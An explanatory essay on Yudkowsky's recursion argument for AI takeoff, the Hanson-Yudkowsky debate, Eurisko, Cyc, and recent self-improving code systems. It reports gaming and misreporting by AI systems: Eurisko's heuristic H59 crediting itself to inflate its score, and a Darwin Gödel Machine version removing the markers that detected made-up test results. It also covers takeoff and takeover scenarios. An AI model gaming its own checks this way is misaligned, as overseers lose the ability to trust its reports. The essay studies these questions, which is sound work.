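# Yudkowsky's Recursion Argument: Self-Improvement in Evolution, Eurisko and AI

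## What does Yudkowsky mean by recursion?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI repeatedly rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, and each version helps to make the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, proposing that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, that each gain would reveal further opportunities, and that they would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

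In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over whether to expect anything of the kind. They did so in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and the posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky thought that at some point in the development of AI there would probably be a fast, local jump in capability, a claim known as FOOM. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, rather than the years or decades other people had in mind. By "local" he meant that one AI would become so much more capable than everything around it that it would quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Most critics rejected the speed, while Hanson mainly rejected the idea that the jump would be local.

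In two posts, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and *...Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect a discontinuous jump: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic", his word for feats that nobody today can foresee. He considered recursion the sharpest break with the past and the hardest of the five to analyze, because people have almost no experience of redesigning their own neural circuitry.

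### The part that stays fixed

Yudkowsky's argument begins by describing history in terms of optimization processes. An optimization process is anything that searches among possible designs and finds ones that score well by some standard. If you assemble a car's parts at random, you will almost certainly not get a working car. Working cars are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, so it takes an optimizer to find one. Natural selection is one optimizer, with reproduction as its standard, and a human engineer is another.

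Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether the products of an optimization process change the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, whose anatomy is vastly more complicated than the routine of mutation, recombination and reproduction behind it, but cats did not change that routine. A few products of evolution did, including cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, and they are rare and important enough that biologists use them to divide the history of life. Otherwise, each adaptation made more adaptations possible, so progress could speed up while selection itself stayed the same.

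Human discoveries also lead to more discoveries, but the people making them have the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Yudkowsky grants that writing and science taught people how to think and changed the pace of history, but he holds that they had only a shallow effect on the brain itself. The first person to invent Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, could not rewrite his own mind to reason by it. Yudkowsky also argues that the advice "test ideas by experiment" can't explain progress by itself, since it would not help a chimpanzee. He compares history so far to someone leaping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands, but his legs stay the same.

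An AI able to understand and rewrite its own code would be changing the part of itself that does the designing. Some things would still be fixed, such as the machine's instruction set and the laws of physics, but they would not do any of the designing.

Yudkowsky did not think every change to the brain would be a break this large. If drugs that each added five IQ points came onto the market one after another, he could believe that the world economy would start doubling about every seven years. The basic structure would still be in place, and a forecaster could keep reasoning from old trends. He considered AI different because all of its optimizing machinery is open to revision.

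### Five levels and an algorithm called X

In *...Recursion, Magic*, dated 25 November 2008, Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any solved problem into five levels.

1. The metacognitive level is the process that designs the thinker. For humans it is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers or, after some point, the AI itself.
2. The cognitive level is the set of algorithms that do the thinking, such as human neural circuitry. Their owner mostly cannot inspect them: people know what they are seeing without knowing how the visual cortex works.
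3. Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out. Science is the standard example.
4. Knowledge is ordinary content, such as how gravity works or how much weight steel can support.
5. The object level is the particular problem at hand, such as building a bridge.

A change at one level of the list affects every level below it. Science entered at the third level and farming at a lower one. No human invention has yet done much to change the second level, the circuitry, which Yudkowsky thinks people underrate because they cannot see it working. As evidence, he compares humans with chimpanzees, whose circuitry is different, and with AI programs into which researchers typed facts by hand, which lacked the circuitry. He thinks those programs had no real knowledge, however many facts they held.

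A week later, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he used the levels to explain recursion. Suppose someone asks a human programmer to write a chess program. The programmer draws on knowledge of chess and search methods, and on programming know-how, and processes all of it with neural circuitry produced by natural selection. A sufficiently advanced AI could write the program in the same way, with its programmers in the role of natural selection. Writing the program would leave the AI unchanged.

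Now suppose the request is for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories, and the AI stores its own memories with X. Its object level, the engineering problem, has become its metacognitive level, because if it finds an improvement, X+1, it can install X+1 in its own code. It will then have a better memory for whatever it does next, including the search for X+2.

Yudkowsky uses "recursion" to mean that an optimizer's output improves the machinery that does its optimizing. (Programmers use the word differently, for a procedure that calls itself.) He wanted a term narrow enough to exclude the invention of farming. Hanson saw no reason for the restriction, because he thought innovation had always opened new ways to innovate. At this stage, Yudkowsky replied only that supporting more inventors with better crops is a different event from rewriting one's own source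 code, and that people have to distinguish the two before they can argue about whether they behave alike.

The memory example shows that an AI's improvement to itself can feed back into its ability to make further improvements, but not how much it would gain. Installing X+1 does not guarantee that X+2 is within the AI's reach, or that memory was what limited its design ability.

### From y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y)

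Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of closing the loop with a bond. It pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, a straight line:

y = m · t

An owner who uses each payment to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest. The rate of growth now depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m · y

The solution is an exponential curve, y = e^(m·t), leaving out the constant for the starting sum. If the bond cost $100, after thirty years the first owner has collected $300 and the second has gained about $1,645. The bonds are identical, so the whole difference comes from connecting the output to the input.

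In general form, recursion changes progress (y) from a function of time, y = f(t), to a process whose speed depends on the progress made so far, dy/dt = f(y). The first equation applies when some constant process keeps working in the background.

A second example, from the post *Sustained Strong Recursion* of 5 December 2008, shows how drastic the change can be. In Yudkowsky's simplified version of Moore's law, chips double in speed about every eighteen months. Yudkowsky supposes that engineers' working time drives this trend, and that the engineers become software running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. The intervals add up to thirty-six months, so infinitely many doublings occur within that time in the model. If y is the working time the engineers have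 experienced, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C.

Yudkowsky noted that physics rules out infinite computation in finite time, so the research curve has to bend at some point. He also called the scenario wholly unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it makes the engineers faster but not smarter. It is useful for showing how the substitution changes a familiar curve.

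The substitution takes a function f that gave an amount and uses it to give a rate. This is legitimate for the software engineers, because the amount was a computing speed, and computing speed sets the rate at which their working time passes. Elsewhere the same move can build acceleration into the answer. The process y = √t slows down continually, but its recursive version, dy/dt = √y, has the solution y = t²/4, which speeds up. So the formula alone is not enough to show that a self-improving AI would accelerate. Someone also has to establish how a given stock of improvements affects the speed of finding more. Hanson made the related point, in reply to the post, that if "recursive" means accelerating growth, then whether any particular scenario is recursive remains an open question.

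Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think anyone could solve equations like these and get anything resembling a description of a self-improving AI. A serious model would need a chain of equations, one for each level, with the output of the last becoming the speed of the first. He took the exercise as a reason to distrust extrapolation, because "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not."

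### How strong the loop is

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to describe the strength of a loop. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The effective neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago ran the first pile of uranium and graphite that sustained its own reaction. Its k was about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers removed, according to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

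*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* compares that figure with a k of 0.9994, a hypothetical value Yudkowsky chose for contrast. The two differ by about a tenth of one percent. If each pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and the number is multiplied by k every generation, then after 10,000 generations the pile with the higher k has around 400,000 neutrons and the other has two or three. Even when k is below 1, each starting neutron sets off others, and the total, 1 + k + k² + k³ + ..., comes to 1/(1 − k), or about 1,667 for a k of 0.9994. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. This threshold is the basis for Yudkowsky's later claim that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode.

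In the AI analogy, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy is loose. Uranium atoms are all alike, but nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each step needs a new invention, so k is an average that can be seen only over many improvements, and nothing keeps it constant as the easy ones run out. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* likewise rejects the idea that self-improving AI works like a nuclear chain reaction.

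An optimizing compiler is a simpler example of self-improvement. A compiler translates a program into the instructions a computer runs, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program faster. Someone could write an optimizing compiler in the language it compiles and run it on its own source code, which would produce a faster compiler. Running the faster version on the same source code would bring no further gain, because optimization preserves what a program does. The faster compiler applies the same optimizations as the slower one, so it produces the same output.

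Yudkowsky notes an exception to this in *...Recursion, Magic*. A compiler may have more possible optimizations to try than it has time for, and stop when its time is up. A faster copy would get further through the search and find more. Suppose the first pass yields a gain of 20%, and assume, unrealistically, that the gain is proportional to the work done. The improved compiler does 1.2 times as much work, so the second pass yields 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. The third yields 1.24 × 20%, or 24.8%. The additions are 20 points, then 4, then 0.8, each a fifth of the last, so k is 0.2 and the speed approaches a limit of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the original.

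This compiler does have a closed loop, which adds five percentage points. With a k of 0.9, the same sum would give a tenfold speedup.

An ordinary compiler improves itself once and stops, which is weaker than sustained recursion. Yudkowsky explained the difference with another investor, a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The man then buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. His cumulative earnings now grow as 100,500 · t instead of 100,000 · t. He has used his earnings to raise his earning rate, but only once, so the growth is still linear. Yudkowsky suggested testing for a feedback loop by giving the man an extra $10,000. If he spends it, his later income doesn't change. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, his income rises and part of the increase goes into raising it again, which is sustained recursion. The software engineers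 pass the same test, because chips six doublings ahead of their own would make their research go 64 times faster by the calendar.

Yudkowsky suggests that insight could keep k from falling as a mind uses up its obvious improvements. By insight he means abstract knowledge of a problem's structure that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He contrasts it with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, later the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and general addition would no longer give them an advantage. A mind that understood addition could have handled every case from the start. Evolution has occasionally come close to this kind of insight. For example, the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins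 than cells were using when it first appeared.

However, insights are unpredictable. Nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful, so even a mind with insight is not guaranteed a k above 1. Yudkowsky argued that a mind without insight can only test small changes to its present design. This was how he explained why Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's 1980s program, stalled even though it could revise its own rules for revising rules.

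## Why did Eurisko stop improving itself?

Eurisko grew out of the Automated Mathematician, or AM, an earlier program that had also stopped making new discoveries. Douglas Lenat wrote AM in the 1970s as a doctoral student at Stanford. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding a search. One heuristic was to find examples of a new concept, and another was to look at extreme cases. AM built addition out of union and multiplication out of addition, then reversed multiplication to get divisors. When it looked for numbers with extremely few divisors, it found the primes.

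After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they were poor guides to arithmetic. He decided that his next program should discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

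### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Lenat first let the heuristics modify one another in the way they had modified mathematical concepts, and the results were terrible. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to one useful definition often produces another. For example, AM could turn a test for sets of sets into a test for lists of lists by changing a single word. A heuristic, however, consisted of two large pieces of Lisp code, an IF part and a THEN part, some of them over a page long, and a blind change to a page of code nearly always breaks it.

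To solve this, Lenat and two colleagues built a new language, RLL (Representation Language Language). It split each heuristic into dozens of labeled slots, which recorded details such as when it applied, what it did, who or what had created it, and a score for its worth. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes started to produce sensible rules again. Eurisko could also add new kinds of slots, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

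Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as everything else, so a heuristic could work on ships, numbers, other heuristics or itself. In one run, Eurisko followed a rule to generalize anything that had often succeeded, and it generalized the heuristic H12 by changing an AND in one of its conditions to an OR. The new version passed its first relevance test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One rule that survived prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

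*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a rule, R26, that improved itself. R26 generated new concepts but used a lot of computing time. When Eurisko applied R26 to itself, it produced a version that also required plenty of time before the next task. The new version proved more useful, and Eurisko eventually archived the old one. Since R26 could also modify other heuristics, this was recursion in Yudkowsky's sense, though the gain came from running a slow rule less often.

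Yudkowsky gives the example of Eurisko starting with the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" and moving on to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Lenat, the second heuristic came from simulated space battles, where Eurisko found that the best choice was usually just short of the most extreme one available.

Letting the program edit its own rules also produced strange failures. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat at first could not see why, then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a conjecture with a high worth appeared. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a little code where the rest of the system could not change it. Another heuristic recommended deleting every machine-written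 heuristic, and Eurisko happened to delete that one among the first.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could check every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet similar to those most human players brought, with twenty large ships that each carried one enormous gun.

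Eurisko made random changes to the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote rules that would have favored the winner, then used those rules to guide the next changes. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It also had one tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko got this idea from a simulated battle in which the only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy could not sink.

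At the tournament in July 1981, a typical opponent's twenty ships sank fifteen of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost five. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Most opponents gave up early, and Eurisko won. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's specific design rules became useless, but the more general ones, including the near-extreme rule, still worked. Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armor. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

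Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko became "world champion" at Traveller, but Lenat and Johnson both describe national tournaments in the United States, after which Eurisko was the top-ranked US player. The result was still impressive, since Lenat had never played the game before the first tournament.

But Eurisko won with Lenat's help. About every twelve hours of running time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he considered wrong and raised the scores of those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognized the value of some it had overlooked and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

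He also admitted that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the 100 left after the first hit could still run the ship.

Eurisko's chip design work, which had more practical aims, was a search for three-dimensional circuits. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, advised on which were worth building. The search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets, and about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. One device combined two basic logic operations, NAND and OR, in a single small unit that could be stacked into arrays. Another, a memory cell, would have worked most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

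### Too little insight or too little knowledge?

In *...Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko "more recursive than either humans or natural selection", because it could change even the rules that changed its rules. Even so, it stopped improving, and Lenat couldn't push it any further. Yudkowsky thought this was because its changes to itself were either blind, like mutations, or followed from some simple rule, with no insight to guide them. Each improvement therefore led to fewer than one further improvement on average, like a nuclear pile with k below 1.

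Lenat drew a different lesson, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. In the mid-1980s he began Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, presented it as a way to fix software that failed on problems its builders had not foreseen. They argued that such a system could ask questions, read and learn for itself once it knew enough.

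Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson replied in *I Heart Cyc* (2008) that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best self-improving AI ever should take seriously what Lenat thought he had learned from it. Lenat thought progress depended on accumulating a great deal of knowledge, which takes time and which many people can share. If he was right, the design of an AI mattered less than people assumed, and a better design was less likely to produce a sudden jump. Yudkowsky's reading of Eurisko implied instead that the next program might take off if it had the right kind of understanding.

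Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. His test was to replace every English word in an AI's database with a random string of letters and see what the AI could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but everything it seemed to know about the real world would be gone. Hanson objected that people would fail the same test, since nobody could hold a conversation if every word they heard or spoke were replaced with a random one.

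Yudkowsky then argued that someone can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson pointed out that computers already did many things no chimpanzee could learn. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best ability to start with.

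Hanson's objection to the random-word test seems right, because the test would also remove the connection between a person's words and the world. But a person who lost their words could still cook dinner or find the way home, while Cyc had no such abilities. That supports Yudkowsky's claim about Cyc. It doesn't show that he was right about Eurisko, which could have lacked knowledge even if Cyc was a poor way to supply it.

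### What the record supports

Eurisko's loop was less closed than Yudkowsky's description suggests. Lenat had made the program's main control procedure editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but every attempt produced bugs. After H59, Eurisko also could not modify some of its code. Lenat was part of the loop too, since he decided each morning which heuristics would survive. Yudkowsky acknowledged this pruning, but nobody knows what Eurisko's k would have been without it, and it may have been lower than the results suggest.

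Many of Eurisko's changes to itself were also minor. It found that EQ, a fast Lisp test for whether two things are the same object, could sometimes replace the slower EQUAL, and it tried swapping the two throughout its code. Most swaps in one direction introduced bugs and most in the other were useless, though a few helped. When it tried to generalize its heuristics, a surprising fraction of the new ones behaved just like the originals. In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slots, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

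This evidence can support both the view that Eurisko lacked knowledge and Yudkowsky's view that it lacked insight. Lenat blamed the failed changes to the control procedure on an "inadequate mastery of programming", which sounds like a lack of knowledge. But knowing which changes to a program will work, and why, is very close to what Yudkowsky meant by insight. The Traveller result counts against the knowledge view, because Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped it there by leaving it with few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. The result also counts slightly against Yudkowsky's view, because the near-extreme rule was an abstract lesson that still worked after the game's rules changed.

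Lenat's 1983 paper offers a third explanation. He concluded that a suitable way to represent knowledge was even more necessary than discovering new heuristics. AM declined as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, because small changes to long definitions rarely produced anything useful. Eurisko could have had the same problem as its concepts grew more complicated, so Lenat wanted it to keep inventing new slots. This explanation fits the details of the two programs better than a general shortage of facts does.

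The stall is poorly documented. Lenat's paper describes the program as a success and ends with plans for more chip design. It mentions that Eurisko ran out of things to try, but only in one game, Traveller. According to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko, the main limit was the need to enter new concepts and heuristics by hand for each subject. If so, the stall depended partly on how much work Lenat was willing to do.

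For decades, outsiders could not check any of this because Lenat did not release Eurisko's code and his papers left out much of what a programmer would need to rebuild it. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Ken Haase at MIT reimplemented Eurisko as Cyrano, which got from set operations to numbers. But Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM seemed to promise never appeared. A 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, asked whether Eurisko might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was glad the code was unpublished. He regarded Eurisko as a first step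 along a dangerous path, in which people throw together whatever works until it is smart enough to take off.

Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a programmer using the name White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found the source code of AM and Eurisko in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been password-protected during Lenat's lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, later got Eurisko running, almost unchanged, on a modern version of the Lisp system it was written for.

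So the program was real, and people can now inspect how it worked. But running it does not reproduce the Traveller victories, which took 1,300 hours of computing on Xerox machines and regular editing by Lenat. The version he kept in memory at Xerox has probably been lost. A useful experiment would be to run the recovered code without anyone pruning the heuristics and see how soon it stops finding good ones.

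### Language models that rewrite code

Some systems from 2025 resemble Eurisko but use a language model to propose the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini models to modify a program, runs and scores each new version automatically, and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. It made a piece of code used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. Gemini was therefore helping to improve its own training, but slowly and weakly. DeepMind described the gains as moderate, with months between rounds of feedback. People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs.

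The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is closer to Eurisko. It is a coding agent, which combines a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites that software. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, so later versions can build on a change that first looked unpromising. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Scores rose less when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes instead of the improved agents, so some of the gains did lead to further gains. The language model, the archive procedure and the tests stayed fixed throughout.

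It also produced a modern version of H59. The researchers rewarded the agent for no longer making up the results of tests it had not run. One version got a high score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results.

These systems are much better than Eurisko at changing code without breaking it, but we can't tell from them which diagnosis was right. A language model is trained on a large amount of text about programming, which gives it the kind of knowledge Lenat thought AI lacked. It can also pick out promising changes instead of trying them blindly, which is closer to what Yudkowsky means by insight. Both abilities come from the same training, so switching to a better model improves both at once.

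The history counts against building that knowledge by hand. Hanson expected AI that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AI that could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing instead. Lenat may still have been right that an AI has to know a great deal before it can improve itself, even though AI did not get that knowledge from Cyc.

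## Does the economy already improve itself recursively?

Hanson thought people had been improving their own ability to improve things for thousands of years. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's posts, he argued that many important innovations gave people control over something they had previously had to accept, and that each new thing they could change opened up ways to improve everything else. He therefore objected to reserving the word "recursive" for changes to the design of minds. He added that such innovations could in principle make growth faster, but that the growth rate had very rarely changed.

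Hanson had made a similar argument ten years earlier. On a mailing list in 1998, Yudkowsky proposed that a "seed AI" might reach a point where each gain in intelligence let it optimize its own code enough to produce an equal or larger gain. Hanson (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, replied that the history of human self-improvement was highly relevant and suggested otherwise. Smarter people are better at making any particular improvement, but people make the easiest and most valuable ones first, leaving harder ones for later. Big, easy improvements are rare, so growth comes mainly from many small ones made across the whole world economy. Hanson granted that an AI could modify parts of its own thinking more easily than a person could, but asked why one isolated machine should find a long series of easy, large improvements.

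### Growth in the largest group that can share

Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, turned this into a general rule. When knowledge builds up in many small pieces that others can use, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. For genes, that system is the species, because the improvements arising in one family are small compared with those that sex spreads through the population. For people, it is everyone they can talk to, copy or trade with.

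By this rule, an AI would grow along with the rest of the economy unless it could share knowledge internally far more easily than with outsiders. Hanson thought the difference would have to be enormous. Ideas already move much more easily within one person's head than between people, yet most innovation comes from ideas people share with one another.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would find it very hard to trade what they had learned, and harder still to trade improvements to their code. Even two copies of one program that each formed a concept of an apple would store it differently. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible versions and then converge on standards. He thought that groups sharing small improvements would beat loners who started from scratch.

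Many copies of an AI can work at once, which Hanson's comparison with a single person leaves out. A thousand copies could pass code and data to each other much faster than a thousand people can teach each other, so they would be more like a company than a lone inventor. They would still have to produce more useful ideas than everyone else combined before they could stop relying on the outside world.

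Hanson also objected to the way Yudkowsky argued. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, he wrote that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, so people should test them on familiar cases, where they know enough to notice mistakes, before applying them to something as remote as superhuman AI. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas they could have tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. His rule protects against bad theories but can leave people unprepared for something new.

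Hanson returned to the subject in February 2010 with *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a parody about a genius who discovers a deep theory of cities. The genius designs a city so efficient that everyone moves there, then uses the profits to design better cities and eventually conquers the world. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well mostly by getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one all at once.

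The comparison is a good argument against a sudden redesign from scratch. It is weaker against an AI that makes thousands of small changes and tests each one, because trying a change on a copy of a program is much easier than rebuilding a neighborhood. Hanson accepted that a mind's architecture can influence how fast it grows. But he doubted that people would soon find one that made as much difference as Yudkowsky expected, perhaps enough for an AI to double its abilities in an hour.

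### Why Engelbart's tools did not take off

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret and plans to continue until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools often improve each other, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He said that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

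Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. The team understood much of what later made computers useful, and it had its own tools years before anyone else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights were not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

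Yudkowsky gave another explanation in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer's brain still has to come up with the arguments. Suppose Engelbart expected his tools to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. The tools would not speed up the brain's own work, including the work of inventing the next tool.

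A small group also has the problem that most of the progress it uses comes from elsewhere. Engelbart's team needed other people's chips, software and science. If a group makes 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with a modern computer was only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that they should measure how much of the gain goes into tools that produce still more gains, rather than the total gain.

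Yudkowsky made up these percentages as an illustration. Both explanations account for what happened to Engelbart, but they lead to different expectations about AI, because AI could take over the hidden work that a computer mouse can't do. The 1% calculation also supports Hanson's position, since a new AI project would get nearly all its chips, electricity and ideas from other people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could gradually automate the intellectual work that others were doing for it. Until it had automated most of that work, its self-improvements would have little effect on its overall progress.

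### Intel with the wrong computers

One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that Moore's Law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers to design chips. Yudkowsky responded in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a version of the test he had used for the investor who finds $10,000. If a feedback loop is strong, a sudden change in the output should cause a large change in the rate of progress.

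Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers in 2008 only computers from 1998, or giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not learn how they worked. If progress depended heavily on computing power, the 2018 machines might cut the time for chips to double in speed from 18 months to about 1.8. He expected the doubling time to be more like 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He guessed that Intel spent much less on computing than on salaries and factories, so computing power was probably not what held it back.

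Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering there running an AI lab, did. Jed wrote that progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power. Shrinking a circuit changes its physics, so engineers had to simulate it again, and the speed of the simulations limited how good the design could be. A large cluster of old machines would not have solved the problem, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted he had not known that Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

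Jed did not predict that chips themselves would improve hundreds of times faster. The number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes many physical experiments that a faster computer would not speed up. He also noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length for years even though computers had become much faster, because chips had become hundreds of times more complicated to design.

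This is one engineer's estimate, but it supports Hanson. Chip design seems to have had a strong feedback loop, in which each generation of computers was needed to design the next. The loop kept progress going at a fairly steady rate without causing a takeoff.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky contrasted Intel with his imaginary engineers who run on the chips they design, and whose ever-faster doublings reach a limit at 36 months. That total assumes they move to faster chips only after each doubling is complete. If the chips improve smoothly and the engineers upgrade continuously, the limit comes sooner. Let y be the number of months of work they have experienced. Their speed doubles with every 18 of those months:

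dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

At that speed, one month of experienced work takes 2^(−y/18) calendar months. The integral over y from zero to infinity is 18/ln 2, or about 26 calendar months.

The model can include setbacks. Yudkowsky supposed that chips stopped improving for ten years of the engineers' own time. If the engineers were already running 64 times faster than people, the delay would last only about eight weeks of calendar time.

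To get these results, Yudkowsky had to put the rest of the economy on the chips too, including the customers and investors, and give the engineers robots that worked as fast as they did. Hanson complained that the model left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. This matters because anything still running at its old speed would eventually limit how fast the chips could improve. For example, if each doubling also needed one month of factory work that nobody could speed up, the engineers could never do better than one doubling a month. Progress would still be extremely fast, but chip speed would not become infinite in a finite time.

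Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky used "recursive" in two senses. Sometimes it meant a loop in which two things help each other grow. Hanson thought the economy was full of such loops and that many of them did not accelerate growth. At other times it meant the mathematical step from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y). A system either takes that step or does not, so Hanson could not see how Engelbart's work could be "insufficiently" recursive.

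Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a matter of how two possible versions of a system would differ. In Intel's case, he asked whether much better or worse computers would change its progress tremendously or only slightly. Hanson said he did not know where Yudkowsky would draw the line between a tremendous change and a slight one. Without that line, the test can show how strong a feedback loop is, but not whether AI belongs in a different category from the rest of the economy.

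### How much AI speeds up AI research

Researchers can now try something close to the Intel test by giving programmers AI tools for some tasks and not others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks, choosing at random which tasks allowed AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

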